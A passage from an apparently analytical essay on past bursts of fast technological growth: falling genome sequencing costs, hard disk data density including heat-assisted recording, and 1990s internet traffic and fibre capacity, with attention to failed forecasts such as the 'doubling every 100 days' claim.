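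Solexa launched its machine in 2006, and Illumina bought Solexa in 2007. NHGRI's centres tested new machines before using them in production, but the chart includes no next-generation data until January 2008. Part of the sudden fall therefore reflects the centres catching up with a much cheaper method that had already existed for a year or more. Only three NHGRI centres remained by 2008, so a decision at any one of them could move the average. A chart of the cheapest method available at each date would probably have started falling earlier and less steeply.

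Costs fell by another factor of 170 between April 2008 and October 2011, when the centres were already using the new machines, so adoption doesn't explain the whole fall. Those machines were immature and easy to improve. Wetterstrand and LoTempio list runs of 35, 45, 50, 75 and 100 rounds in the centres' reports. Reading 100 bases instead of 35 nearly triples the data from each cluster, and manufacturers were also fitting more clusters on each slide.

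Increased spending played almost no part in the faster fall in sequencing costs. NHGRI's budget for its centres fell from about $124 million in 2007 to $110 million in 2011, while the data they produced each quarter rose nearly 3,500-fold. Developers could raise training compute by spending more, but sequencing costs could keep falling that quickly only as long as engineers kept finding large improvements to the machines.

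### Why the fall stalled after 2011

One explanation is that few large improvements to this kind of machine were left. Longer reads, for example, need more rounds, but the copies in a cluster gradually fall out of step and blur the signal, so each extra round adds less usable data. NHGRI's costs also include labour, overheads and sample preparation, which a better camera does little to reduce. These hardly mattered when a genome cost $7 million, but their share of the total was bound to grow as the cost of the chemistry fell.

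Rob Carlson, who has tracked the price of reading and writing DNA for many years, wrote on his blog synthesis (2014) that prices had "stopped falling precipitously", mainly because the market lacked real competition. Illumina's machines produced so much of the world's sequence data that the company was in effect setting prices for the whole industry. Rivals might push Illumina to build better machines, he argued, but it had no reason to pass the savings on to customers until a rival threatened its market share.

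Several facts support Carlson. Illumina still had about 80% of the market in 2022. Experts told Hernandez (2018), in *An Orthogonal Approach to Genome Sequencing*, that competition had slowed, at a time when costs had levelled off. According to Worth's *New DNA sequencing technology could fuel precision medicine*, Illumina's hold on the market was strong enough for the US Federal Trade Commission to block its purchase of a much smaller rival. When Illumina released its HiSeq X machines in 2014, it offered their low cost only for human genomes. Carlson passed on a report that the restriction was in the software, not the hardware or chemistry. If so, Illumina was choosing which customers got the lower price, which a company with strong competitors can rarely do.

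But Carlson also expected no substantial fall in prices until a serious competitor appeared. That was wrong, at least for large centres, whose costs dropped by two-thirds in 2015, when Illumina was as dominant as ever. Costs continued to fall gradually over the following years, and *Séquençage d’ADN, la fin d’un quasi-monopole ?* (2023), a French column on the industry, describes a decade of steady decreases with comparatively little competition.

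The timing also weakens Carlson's argument. The fall in costs stalled suddenly around the start of 2012, when the centres were still reporting data from two rival systems, Roche's 454 and Applied Biosystems' SOLiD. NHGRI dropped those from its reports only at the beginning of 2013. This doesn't refute Carlson, because Illumina had been well ahead of both for some time, but it makes a sudden loss of competition an unlikely cause of the stall.

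Illumina's market power explains why laboratories paid more for sequencing than it cost Illumina, but it explains less well why the cost to laboratories stopped halving every five months. Even if Illumina had charged half as much throughout, that cost would have fallen by half at most. Staying on the fast trend from October 2011 to April 2015 would have required more than eight halvings, so most of the slowdown must have come from the technology.

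### The HiSeq X Ten

Illumina sold the HiSeq X Ten as a set of ten machines for centres that wanted to sequence very large numbers of human genomes. The company claimed a cost of $1,000 per genome. NHGRI's cost per genome fell from $4,211 in April 2015 to $1,363 in July and $1,245 in October, and the centres' data output rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next.

Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the chemistry was "largely unchanged" and that the gains came from running many instruments in parallel. After this one drop, the corrected cost in October 2018 was about the same as three years earlier. The change in 2008, by contrast, made several years of further improvement possible.

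Illumina announced the machines in January 2014, a year and a half before they affected NHGRI's figures. An average over the machines that centres own will lag behind the best machine on sale, as a commenter on *Progress review genome sequencing June 2019* pointed out. The plateau in NHGRI's data therefore lasted longer than the plateau in the technology. If we date the drop to early 2014 instead of mid-2015, the plateau lasted about two years rather than three and a half.

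### A forecast from the middle of the burst

In January 2011 the anthropologist John Hawks forecast that the cost of a human genome at 4-fold coverage would drop below $100 by the end of 2014, with "a good chance" that it would be under $50. Khan (2011), in *The $50 genome in 2014?*, quoted the forecast with approval. Hawks described sequencing costs as falling tenfold every two years, which is a halving time of 7 months. That was slower than the average decline since 2007, so he was not simply extrapolating from the period of fastest decline.

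NHGRI's standard is 30-fold coverage, so its January 2015 cost of $3,970 converts to $529 for four-fold coverage. The forecast of $100 was too low by a factor of five, and the hoped-for $50 by a factor of more than ten. The centres' costs for four-fold coverage did not fall to $100 until 2019 and had not reached $50 when the series ended in 2022.

Hawks's predictions are closer to advertised prices. The $1,000 genome Illumina claimed in 2014 had 30-fold coverage. If the cost scales with the amount of data, 4-fold coverage would cost about $133, close to his $100, although preparing a sample costs the same at any coverage. He also expected "real" $1,000 genomes in 2012. Illumina announced one in 2014, and NHGRI's figures first fell below $1,000 in 2019.

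Starting from the $7,743 of October 2011, a forecaster could have chosen any of three halving times.

| Assumed halving time | Forecast for Jan 2015 | Forecast for May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 months, as in 2007–2011 | $30 | about a hundredth of a cent |
| 20 months, as in 2001–2007 | $1,900 | $86 |
| 48 months, as in 2011–2015 (not yet known) | $4,400 | $1,200 |
| Actual cost | $3,970 | $525 |

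Extrapolating from the burst gives a 2022 cost that is too low by a factor of nearly five million. A forecast that assumed a return to the old trend would have been too low by a factor of six, a reasonable error over more than ten years. After the burst, then, the cost fell more slowly than it had before it.

The burst brought by the new machines permanently lowered the cost of sequencing. If costs had kept halving every 20 months from 2001, a genome in October 2011 would have cost about $1.3 million, or 168 times the actual figure. By May 2022 the gap had narrowed, but a genome would still have cost about $14,000, or 27 times the actual figure.

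By about 2016, NHGRI was writing in its fact sheet that innovation did "not appear to be slowing" and that it expected costs to fall further. The cost did keep falling, but slowly, dropping 58% from October 2015 to May 2022, about as much as it had in the three months from January to April 2008.

### Prices since 2022

NHGRI's series ends in May 2022, and nothing has replaced it. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anything will, because laboratories now use several kinds of sequencing whose outputs differ. Machines that read much longer pieces of DNA, for example, cost more per base but can reconstruct parts of a genome that short reads miss. The figures since 2022 are prices rather than costs, and they come mostly from companies that sell sequencing.

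In September 2022, Illumina announced the NovaSeq X series, which it said would sequence a genome for $200. Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person’s genetic code* (2022) put the going rate at about $600 at the time. New rivals had just entered the market, and Jay Shendure, a professor of genome sciences at the University of Washington, told Axios that the new machines were "Illumina's response to the competition" (*There's a new competition for faster, cheaper DNA sequencing*, 2022). This is better evidence for Carlson's argument than anything from the plateau, but it isn't conclusive, since Illumina must have been developing the machines for years before those rivals launched.

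By 2024, Complete Genomics was promoting a genome for under $100. Another rival, Ultima Genomics, sells the UG 100, which can sequence more than 30,000 genomes a year at 30-fold coverage, according to Carlson's update on synthesis (2025). That is one genome every 17 or 18 minutes from a single machine. When a genome cost around $1,300, Broad Institute's *Opinionome* reported that the institute's whole sequencing operation, one of the largest in the world, produced one every 12 minutes. Roche has also returned to the market, and Switzerland Omics' *The real industry bottleneck after genome sequencing* (2026) describes it as competing with Illumina on speed and accuracy while the machines become a commodity.

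These prices are not directly comparable with those on NHGRI's chart. A headline price usually covers the chemicals for one genome on a machine running at full capacity. It may leave out the machine, staff, sample preparation and overheads, all of which NHGRI tried to count. Sources disagree about what the $1,000 genome of 2014 covered. The Broad Institute's page says it excluded indirect costs such as labour and electricity, whereas Illumina's *The 1000 dollar genome* says its figures include sample preparation, depreciation and labour. Once the HiSeq X Ten was in use, NHGRI's full cost came to about $1,250 to $1,400, so the $1,000 claim was not far off.

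Retail prices are an even less reliable guide to costs. In 2019, Dante charged $700 and Veritas $600 for whole-genome sequencing sold to the public. They had earlier held sales at $200 and $300, which the commenter on the 2019 progress review thought were probably tests of demand.

The amount laboratories budget is more informative. *Sequencing Costs*, a guide for researchers planning experiments, uses $3 per billion bases, which most of the latest machines could achieve in August 2025. At 30-fold coverage, that is $270 a genome before sample preparation, still more than the $200 Illumina had promised three years earlier.

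The fall in price has either sped up again or continued at much the same rate, depending on which of these numbers one accepts. If the price fell from $600 in September 2022 to $100 in September 2024, it halved every nine months, faster than at any time since 2011 apart from the 2015 drop. If it fell from $600 to the $270 of August 2025, it halved every 30 months, close to the average since 2011. Advertised prices over a longer period support the slower rate, as they fell from $1,000 in January 2014 to $100 in September 2024, halving every three years or slightly more. There is no common measure of full cost after 2022, so the nine-month figure comes from comparing a market price with one company's claim.

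## Data density on hard disks, from 1956

Growth in the density of data on hard disks sped up twice, while the fall in sequencing costs sped up only once. Density doubled about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, every 19 months for most of the 1990s, and roughly once a year from 1998 to 2002. Growth then slowed in stages until density was almost flat. By 2023, density was growing far more slowly than before the first speed-up.

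A hard disk drive stores data as magnetised patches on one or more spinning disks. A head just above each surface writes and reads the patches. Areal density is the number of bits per square inch of surface, calculated by multiplying the bits per inch of track by the number of tracks per inch. According to the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*, IBM's RAMAC, the first hard disk drive, had 100 bits per inch of track and 20 tracks per inch in 1956, or 2,000 bits per square inch.

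Each of those bits was about 1.3 millimetres wide and a quarter of a millimetre long. In 2014 and 2015, drives reached 1 terabit (Tb), or a trillion bits, per square inch. At that density, a bit measures 51 nanometres by 13, according to *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026), a talk by a researcher at the drive maker Seagate.

### Growth rates by period

The museum gives growth rates for the first 35 years, and *The Future of Tape* (Lantz, 2024) gives a rate for each period since 1991. At IBM, Lantz develops magnetic tape, a competitor to hard disks, but his figures are close to those from other sources.

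| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 50% | 21 months |
| 1971–1991 | 25% | 37 months |
| 1991–1998 | 55% | 19 months |
| 1998–2002 | 108% | 11 months |
| 2003–2009 | 39% | 25 months |
| 2009–2018 | 7.6% | 9.5 years |
| 2018–2023 | 2.6% | 27 years |

The break dates are approximate. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn (2017), in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, extend the 39% phase to 2011. They also calculate average growth of 14% a year from 2008 to 2016, when density rose from 380 to 1,100 gigabits (Gb) per square inch, doubling about every five years. That average includes the last fast year, 2009, when density grew 39% by their figures. It then grew 20% in 2010, 18% in 2011 and not at all in 2012.

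Drive capacity grew faster than density because manufacturers added disks, so a chart of capacity per drive would have hidden much of the slowdown in density. Fontana and colleagues note that drives went from 4 terabytes (TB) to 10 TB by moving from four disks to seven or eight, so each disk held only about a third more. Between 2016 and 2021 the largest drives doubled to 20 TB, with nine disks, while density stayed around 1.1 terabits per square inch, according to Tom's Hardware. The extra disks explain only about a third of that doubling. Slightly wider disks helped, and the largest drives were probably also catching up with densities that smaller drives had already reached.

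### What the new read heads allowed

Until 1991, drives read data with a coil. A magnetised patch moving past the coil produces a small voltage, which depends on the patch's speed and the strength of its field. Smaller patches therefore gave weaker signals, especially on small disks, whose surfaces move past the coil more slowly.

Magnetoresistive (MR) heads instead use a thin strip of metal whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. The drive passes a current through the strip and measures the change. The signal is stronger than a coil's and doesn't depend on the speed of the disk. Grochowski and Halem wrote in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (2003) that MR heads allowed more bits per inch of track, smaller drives and faster rotation. An MR strip can only read, so drives kept a coil for writing, and engineers could design each part for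 its own job.

Giant magnetoresistive (GMR) heads followed in the late 1990s. They have two magnetic layers separated by a non-magnetic layer a few atoms thick. Their resistance is low when the magnetic layers are magnetised in the same direction and high when they are magnetised in opposite directions. The difference is several times larger than in an MR strip, so a GMR head can read a smaller patch with a weaker field. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* credits these heads with taking density to about 100 Gb per square inch.

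On Grochowski and Halem's chart, growth rises to 60% a year around the first MR head and to 100% around the first GMR head. These heads were only part of the change, as they also list finer write heads, disks coated with thin metal films, heads that flew closer to the surface, and better signal processing. These improvements reinforced one another, because a drive can use smaller bits only if it can both write and read them.

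Laboratory results were an early sign that the fastest growth would end. Lantz also tracks the densities that researchers demonstrated before they reached products. These grew 39% a year from 1991 to 1998, tripled in 1999, and then grew only 34% a year from 2000 to 2008. Product density grew faster than that in almost every year up to 2002, which shrank the laboratories' lead. By 2003, according to Grochowski and Halem, the best laboratory heads reached only two or three times the density of drives in production. At 100% a year, that lead equalled 12 to 19 months of growth. Product growth then fell to 39% a year, close to the laboratory rate. Part of the fast phase was therefore catch-up growth, like the rapid growth of language models before 2020.

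### Why bits cannot keep shrinking

The magnetic layer of a disk consists of tiny grains, and each bit covers many of them. With fewer grains per bit, the boundaries between bits become more ragged and the signal noisier. Making bits smaller therefore means making the grains smaller too.

Heat can flip a small grain's magnetisation at random, which destroys data. How long a grain lasts depends on two energies. One is the energy needed to flip it, KV, where V is the grain's volume and K measures how strongly the material resists flipping. The other is the thermal energy kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The standard formula is roughly

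average time before a flip ≈ 1 nanosecond × e^(KV ÷ kT)

| KV ÷ kT | Average time before a grain flips |
|---|---|
| 60 | 3.6 billion years |
| 40 | 7 years |
| 30 | 3 hours |

Halving the volume of a very stable grain can cut the time it holds its magnetization from billions of years to a few hours. Engineers can compensate with a material that has a higher K, but the head then needs a stronger field to write to it. Lantz notes that the industry has run out of known materials for producing stronger write fields. Physicists call this conflict between a clean signal, stable data and writability the "trilemma" of magnetic recording.

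In the mid-1990s Stanley Charap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated that heat would start to erase data at about 40 Gb per square inch. A research project led by his colleague Mark Kryder found ways to raise this limit to about 100 Gb, mainly by narrowing the tracks faster than the bits got shorter. Drives on sale in 2003 stored about 70 Gb per square inch, 35 million times the density of the RAMAC. The annual doublings thus ended close to the calculated limit.

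Perpendicular recording raised that limit almost tenfold. Until then, drives had magnetised bits along the surface of the disk. Magnetising them at right angles to the surface allows a stronger write field, so the disk can use material with a higher K and smaller grains. Density kept growing by 30–40% a year during the changeover, much more slowly than it had with the first GMR heads.

Grochowski and Halem wrote in 2003 that earlier predictions of a limit had "all been proven wrong", although they expected growth to slow from 100% a year. But one prediction made when density was still doubling every year has held up. Researchers expected perpendicular recording to reach its limit at about 1 Tb per square inch, according to *AC noise reduction based on exchange coupled grains for heat-assisted-magnetic recording* (2017). The Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR)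 finally arrives* reports that two decades later, it had nearly reached its limit at 1.2 Tb per square inch.

Besides physics, floods and falling sales may have prolonged the slowdown, but they came too late to have started it. The floods disrupted drive production in Thailand in 2011, and demand fell as buyers switched to flash memory, which stores data on chips. Rosenthal (2016), in *The medium term prospects for long term*, dates the slowdown in falling storage costs to 2010. Density growth halved that same year and drive sales peaked at 652 million, by Fontana and colleagues' count.

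### A curve to infinity in 2008

In 2002, the density data would have supported a forecast of hyperbolic growth. If we assign each growth rate to the middle of its period, the doubling time was 37 months in 1981, 19 months in mid-1994 and 11 months in 2000. It fell by about 1.4 months a year over both intervals. A straight line through those three points reaches zero in 2008, when density would have become infinite. Grochowski and Halem's rounder rates of 60% and 100% give the same year.

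Density in 2008 was actually 380 Gb per square inch, and the doubling time had risen to about two years. The fit had looked good because it used only three growth rates. It also left out the years before 1971, when density grew twice as fast as in the next two decades.

Even sustaining the 2002 growth rate was impossible. Doubling the density every year from 70 Gb per square inch in 2003 would have made each bit smaller than an atom by about 2020.

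### Kryder's forecasts

Kryder became better known for forecasting density than for his work on the limit. By 2005 he was Seagate's chief technology officer, and the *Scientific American* article "Kryder's Law" described how disk density had outpaced Moore's law. Seagate had just started shipping drives with 110 Gb per square inch, and Kryder expected 400 or 500 Gb within four years and a terabit in about six.

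The first forecast was slightly too low, since density reached 530 Gb in 2009. Computerwoche's *50 years of hard disk drive innovation* reported a more cautious forecast from Hitachi in 2006, of 345 Gb in drives by 2009. The terabit density Kryder predicted arrived three or four years late, and density in 2011 was 750 Gb. His forecast implied growth of about 44% a year, less than half the peak rate, so he had allowed for a large slowdown.

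Kryder was much further off about how people would use the drives. He predicted that the average US consumer would soon own 10 to 20 of them, in phones, cameras and household appliances. Those products came to use flash memory instead. Disk makers sold about 125 million drives in the year to March 2025, less than a fifth of the 2010 peak.

The forecast that failed badly came four years later. Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, projected a small drive for 2020 with two 2.5-inch disks, a capacity of about 40 TB and a price of about $40. They assumed that density would keep growing about 40% a year, which was almost exactly the average since 2003. For density alone, the calculation is:

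- Density in 2009: 530 Gb per square inch
- Growth over 11 years: 1.4¹¹ ≈ 40
- Forecast for 2020: 530 × 40 ≈ 21,000 Gb, or 21 Tb per square inch
- Actual density in 2020: about 1.1 to 1.2 Tb

The forecast was too high by a factor of nearly 20. The largest full-size drives of 2020 held 18 to 20 TB, half of what Kryder and Kim expected from the small drive, and an 18 TB model needed nine disks. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news article about the same study, gave the 2020 capacity as only "more than 14 TB". That figure may come from ten years of 40% annual growth, starting with a 500 GB drive. But even 14 TB would require 7 TB on each small disk, and the larger disks in the 18 TB drive held 2 TB each.

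By 2014 the forecast was out of reach. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) noted that small drives held 500 to 667 GB per disk, compared with the 20 TB needed by 2020. Growing from 500 GB to 20 TB in six years would have required an increase of about 85% a year.

Kryder and Kim's forecast price for 2020 works out at $1 per terabyte. IT Brew's *IEEE roadmap predicts 60 terabyte hard drives by 2028* (2024) puts the actual cost at $13.60 per terabyte in 2022. Their main conclusion was sounder, as they expected other kinds of storage to struggle to match disks on cost per terabyte, and disks were still cheaper than flash in 2026.

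Kryder and Kim based their forecast on a moderate growth rate that had held for about six years and was well below the peak. Growth still halved in the year after they published. The terabit limit for perpendicular recording was already well known when they published. At 40% a year, drives would reach it in about two years, so the other nine years of the forecast depended on a method that nobody had yet put into a product.

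### Heat-assisted recording

That method was heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). A laser in the head heats a tiny spot on the disk to more than 400 °C, usually for less than a nanosecond. The heat makes the spot much easier to magnetise, so an ordinary write field is enough. Once the spot cools, it again resists changes to its magnetisation. Manufacturers can therefore use iron-platinum grains that are small and stable but too hard to write at room temperature.

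Seagate began work on HAMR in the late 1990s and took about 25 years to turn the idea into a mass-produced drive. *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014) reports that the first recording demonstration, in 2009, reached 250 Gb per square inch. That was less than half the density of drives already on sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap*, Seagate repeatedly promised large-scale production "next year" from about 2016. The part that focuses the heat was unreliable, the disks wore out under repeated heating, and too many drives failed in manufacturing. Volume production began in 2024.

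Such a long wait for an improvement had been rare for disks. Rosenthal (2013), in *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW*, discusses a model by Ashish Sood and colleagues in which technologies improve in sudden steps with waits between them. In their data, which ended in 2009, disks improved about every 15 months, the shortest wait of any technology they studied. The steps were so small and frequent that the record looked like a smooth exponential, and there was little reason to expect that the industry could wait more than a decade for the next large step.

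HAMR has increased density as well as capacity. El Batal and Prohofsky (2025), in *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution*, a Seagate presentation, compare two drives with ten disks each:

| Drive | Capacity | Capacity per disk |
|---|---|---|
| Without HAMR | 24 TB | 2.4 TB |
| With HAMR, second generation | 40 TB | 4 TB |

The number of disks is the same, so the 67% gain comes from storing more on each one. Seagate (2026) announced in March that the second generation was in production for two large cloud companies, in drives of up to 44 TB. The largest drives usually reach their full capacity by overlapping the tracks like roof tiles. Heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+* gives a capacity of at least 4 TB per disk without overlapping.

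Seagate's capacity figures don't include areal density. Tom's Hardware's *60TB hard drives arriving in 2028 according to industry roadmap* describes a roadmap that puts a 40 TB drive at about 2 Tb per square inch. If that is right, density has grown about 17% a year from the 1.26 Tb per square inch that Lantz gives for 2023, and is doubling every four and a half years. Capacity per disk in the first HAMR drives grew at a similar rate, about 15% a year, from 3 TB in early 2024 to 4 TB in early 2026.

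These rates are within or close to the 15–20% a year that Lantz expected from HAMR. They are several times the growth rate from 2018 to 2023, but below the 25% a year of the 1970s and 1980s. They also apply only to the densest drives, from one of the three remaining manufacturers. Toshiba's 28 TB drive has 11 disks, or about 2.5 TB per disk, hardly more than Seagate's drives without HAMR. Western Digital reaches 40 TB without HAMR by using 11 disks and overlapping tracks, and plans to start producing HAMR drives in volume around 2027.

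The two fast phases left density much higher than the old trend of 25% growth a year would have, but the gap has been closing. In 1990, drives stored about 100 million bits per square inch. At 25% a year, they would have stored 7 Gb per square inch in 2009, but actual density was 76 times higher. By 2023 the old trend would have reached 158 Gb, and actual density was only eight times higher.

Seagate's laboratory drives have reached about 7 TB per disk, and the company plans drives of more than 80 TB for 2031. With ten disks, that would be about 8 TB per disk, a doubling in five years, so Seagate is not assuming further acceleration. Even this pace may be optimistic. Seagate once expected to sell a 50 TB drive by 2026, but TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* (July 2026) reported that customers would not begin testing one until late 2027.

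## Internet traffic and optical fibre capacity, from 1990

Growth in US internet traffic sped up for only about two years. Traffic doubled once a year in the early 1990s, every three to four months in 1995 and 1996, and about once a year again from 1997. Most people who relied on the fast rate heard about it after it had ended. Telecom companies and their investors kept planning for it until about 2000, while new optical equipment was rapidly multiplying the data a single fibre could carry.

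### Estimating traffic on private networks

The best estimates come from Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs, who published them in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) and updated them in *Growth of the Internet* (2001). They counted the bytes that crossed the long-distance networks, or backbones, each month.

Measuring internet traffic was easy until the end of 1994, because the US National Science Foundation paid for the main backbone, NSFNET, and published its traffic. The series then broke off as regional networks moved to commercial providers. *Seeing Double* (1995), a post to a network engineers' mailing list, shows NSFNET's inbound traffic falling from a peak of 90 billion packets in November 1994 to 36 billion by April 1995. The commercial providers rarely released figures, so Coffman and Odlyzko's table has a question mark for 1995, the first year of the burst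 of faster growth.

For December 1997, they estimated the total in several ways:

- **Exchange points.** The public sites where networks hand traffic to each other carried about 1,200 terabytes (TB) a month. Coffman and Odlyzko assumed that half of all backbone traffic never left one company's network and that 40% of the rest changed hands privately. The public sites would then see 30% of the total, which makes the total about 4,000 TB.
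- **One company's share.** The phone company MCI reported 170 TB a week, or about 740 TB a month, and supposedly carried 20–30% of backbone traffic. That gives 2,500 to 3,700 TB.
- **Home users.** About 20 million accounts were online for 25 hours a month at 5,000 bits per second, which comes to roughly 1,000 TB. Offices had more computers than homes, so the total should be at least 2,000 TB.

The methods agree to within a factor of two, which is enough to tell a doubling every year from a doubling every three months.

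| December to December | Traffic, TB a month | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 1.0 to 16.3 | 16x | 12 months |
| 1994–1996 | 16.3 to 1,500 | 92x | 3.7 months |
| 1996–2000 | 1,500 to 20,000–35,000 | 13x to 23x | 11 to 13 months |

The 1994 figure covers only NSFNET, which was already losing traffic to other networks. If total internet traffic was twice as high, the doubling time during the burst was 4.3 months.

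The burst may also have been shorter than two years. Between mid-1996 and December 1997, MCI's traffic tripled and traffic through the public exchange points grew 2.5-fold, which implies that traffic was already doubling only about once a year. In slides from 2001, CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, accepted the fast rate only "maybe for a few months in 1995-1996".

In an earlier burst, the number of packets on NSFNET grew 62.5-fold in the 30 months from July 1988, doubling every five months. Growth then slowed to doubling every year in the early 1990s.

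### Why traffic jumped

Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the burst to the arrival of easy-to-use web browsers. Millions of people got internet access at home or at work, and web pages contained pictures, which take far more data than text.

Traffic grew much more slowly at organisations that were already online. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, incoming traffic grew fivefold in the two years to November 1996, while US backbone traffic grew about 90-fold. On SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew about 2.5-fold a year throughout the 1990s, and the web did not noticeably change the rate.

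The burst therefore looks like catch-up growth. Many homes and offices already had a computer and a phone line, and the web gave them a reason to connect. Each new user added traffic immediately but could join only once, so later growth had to come from more gradual increases in use.

A shortage of equipment also helped to end the burst. In 2010, Odlyzko asked network engineers what they remembered of those years. According to his summary, several networks slowed in 1997 because manufacturers could not supply equipment that was fast enough and local phone companies were slow to provide lines. The networks then added capacity quickly in 1997 and 1998. If the shortage had been holding back much demand, traffic growth should have sped up again, but traffic continued to double about once a year.

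In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. In a press release, it described use of the new capacity as "brisk" and took this as evidence of suppressed demand. But JANET's own statistics, which Coffman and Odlyzko checked, show that traffic rose by less than a third.

### "Doubling every 100 days"

The fast rate became famous through the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. The claim came from UUNet, which ran the world's largest internet backbone and was a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an industry association's report that traced the claim to a February 1997 WorldCom press release.

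Later that year, a white paper by the software company Inktomi attributed the figure to Michael O'Dell, UUNet's chief scientist. The white paper's data stopped at the end of 1996. In April 1998, the US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in a report on the digital economy, citing UUNet and the white paper. The Associated Press then reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, "the government said", although the figure came from a company and was for 1996.

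Coffman and Odlyzko published their correction six months later, but it had little effect. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. That autumn James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, Crowe used this as proof that fibre supply could not meet demand. UUNet's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post in September 2000 that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

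Part of the confusion was between traffic and capacity. After going through speeches and papers by O'Dell and John Sidgmore, a senior WorldCom executive, Odlyzko concluded in a 2010 message that they were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNet's own network. By Coffman and Odlyzko's count, UUNet's backbone grew from the equivalent of fewer than 50 high-speed lines in mid-1996 to about 400 at the end of 1997, doubling at least every six months. In another 2010 message, Odlyzko cited an email from the end of 2000 in which O'Dell said that traffic was doubling each year and capacity was growing eightfold.

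WorldCom gave a similar explanation after the market crashed. Its officials said the 100-day figure had referred to capacity and denied misleading anyone, according to Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. But Boyne had spoken of usage, and people familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that it routinely counted capacity as traffic.

Many engineers knew the claim was false, and those at large networks told Odlyzko they had been sure of it by the late 1990s. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession, and others because the claim helped them win budgets. Newcomers at small companies often believed it because their own traffic was growing very fast. Traffic at the London Internet Exchange grew 5.5-fold in one year in the late 1990s, according to a press release that Jeremy Orbell of the exchange found in 2010.

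At the end of 2000, AT&T's internet division was still telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. At a meeting with its managers, Odlyzko showed that traffic was only about doubling each year. AT&T's own internet traffic was growing fourfold, so its market share was doubling rather than collapsing. Many at the meeting seemed disappointed, because the story that AT&T was falling behind had been useful for getting money out of the company.

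### Extending the burst to 2000

Someone who believed the claim at the end of 1996 could have made this forecast:

- Traffic in December 1996: 1,500 TB a month
- Time to December 2000: 1,461 days, or 14.6 doublings
- Growth: 2¹⁴·⁶ ≈ 25,000
- Forecast: about 37 million TB a month
- Actual traffic: 20,000 to 35,000 TB a month

The forecast was more than a thousand times too high. It would have required the roughly 150 million Americans online in 2000 to average about 750,000 bits per second each, day and night. Most users had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits per second, and they were typically online for less than an hour a day. Odlyzko made a similar calculation starting from 1994 and blamed the claim's persistence on "innumeracy".

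A forecaster who assumed that traffic would go back to doubling every year would have predicted 24,000 TB, well within the range of the estimates. But the burst had a lasting effect on the level of traffic. If traffic had instead doubled every year from 1994, the backbones would have carried about 1,000 TB a month at the end of 2000, roughly 20 to 30 times less than they did.

Rapid growth in data communication had slowed before. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970, then apparently 25–30% a year in the 1970s. Coffman and Odlyzko point out that if the earlier rate had continued, the country would have had 200 billion modems by 2000.

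### Many colours in one fibre

An optical fibre carries data as pulses of laser light in a thin strand of glass. The light fades, and after 100 kilometres only about 1% is left. Carriers therefore used to install regenerators every few tens of kilometres to turn the light into an electrical signal, clean it up and send it on with another laser.

Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) sends light from several lasers of slightly different colours down the same fibre. Each colour carries its own stream of data, and a filter separates them at the far end. On links with regenerators, WDM saved fibre but little equipment, because every colour needed its own regenerator at each regeneration site.

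The optical amplifier removed that cost. It contains a few metres of fibre doped with erbium, which a separate laser charges with energy. When a signal passes through, the erbium atoms release additional light of the same colour. One amplifier can strengthen dozens of colours at once without converting them into electricity, so a carrier could add a colour by changing only the equipment at the two ends.

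Around 1990, according to Coffman and Odlyzko, carriers and most of their suppliers expected demand to grow about as fast as phone calls, roughly 10% a year, and argued that WDM was unnecessary. Around 1995, the common view was that eight colours per fibre would be enough for the foreseeable future. Traffic then surged, and these expectations proved much too cautious, which probably made the next set of forecasts easier to believe.

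Essiambre and Tkach report in *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (2012) that the capacity of a single fibre grew 10,000-fold in the three decades to 2012, but only tenfold in the last of those decades. Capacity therefore doubled every two years on average until about 2002, and every three years afterwards. Growth was much faster during the telecom boom. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, advances in WDM raised the potential capacity of a fibre about a hundredfold, a doubling every seven months.

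### The fibre glut

Over the same four years, the total length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew about fivefold. Each fibre's potential capacity also grew a hundredfold, so the country could in principle carry 500 times as much data as before.

Demand grew far less, because phone calls still made up most long-distance traffic and were growing only about 8% a year. Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates imply that total traffic, including calls and private company networks, only roughly doubled between the end of 1997 and the end of 2000.

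But the builders' conclusion did follow from their premise. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, it would have grown 25,000-fold, and total long-distance traffic more than a thousandfold, so even a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been too small. Crowe's argument that fibre would run short was wrong because it assumed too high a growth rate.

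By 2002, according to Dreazen, carriers were using only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States, and the price of capacity had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years. Most long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy. Odlyzko estimated that the industry had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere (The Economist, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter*, 2003).

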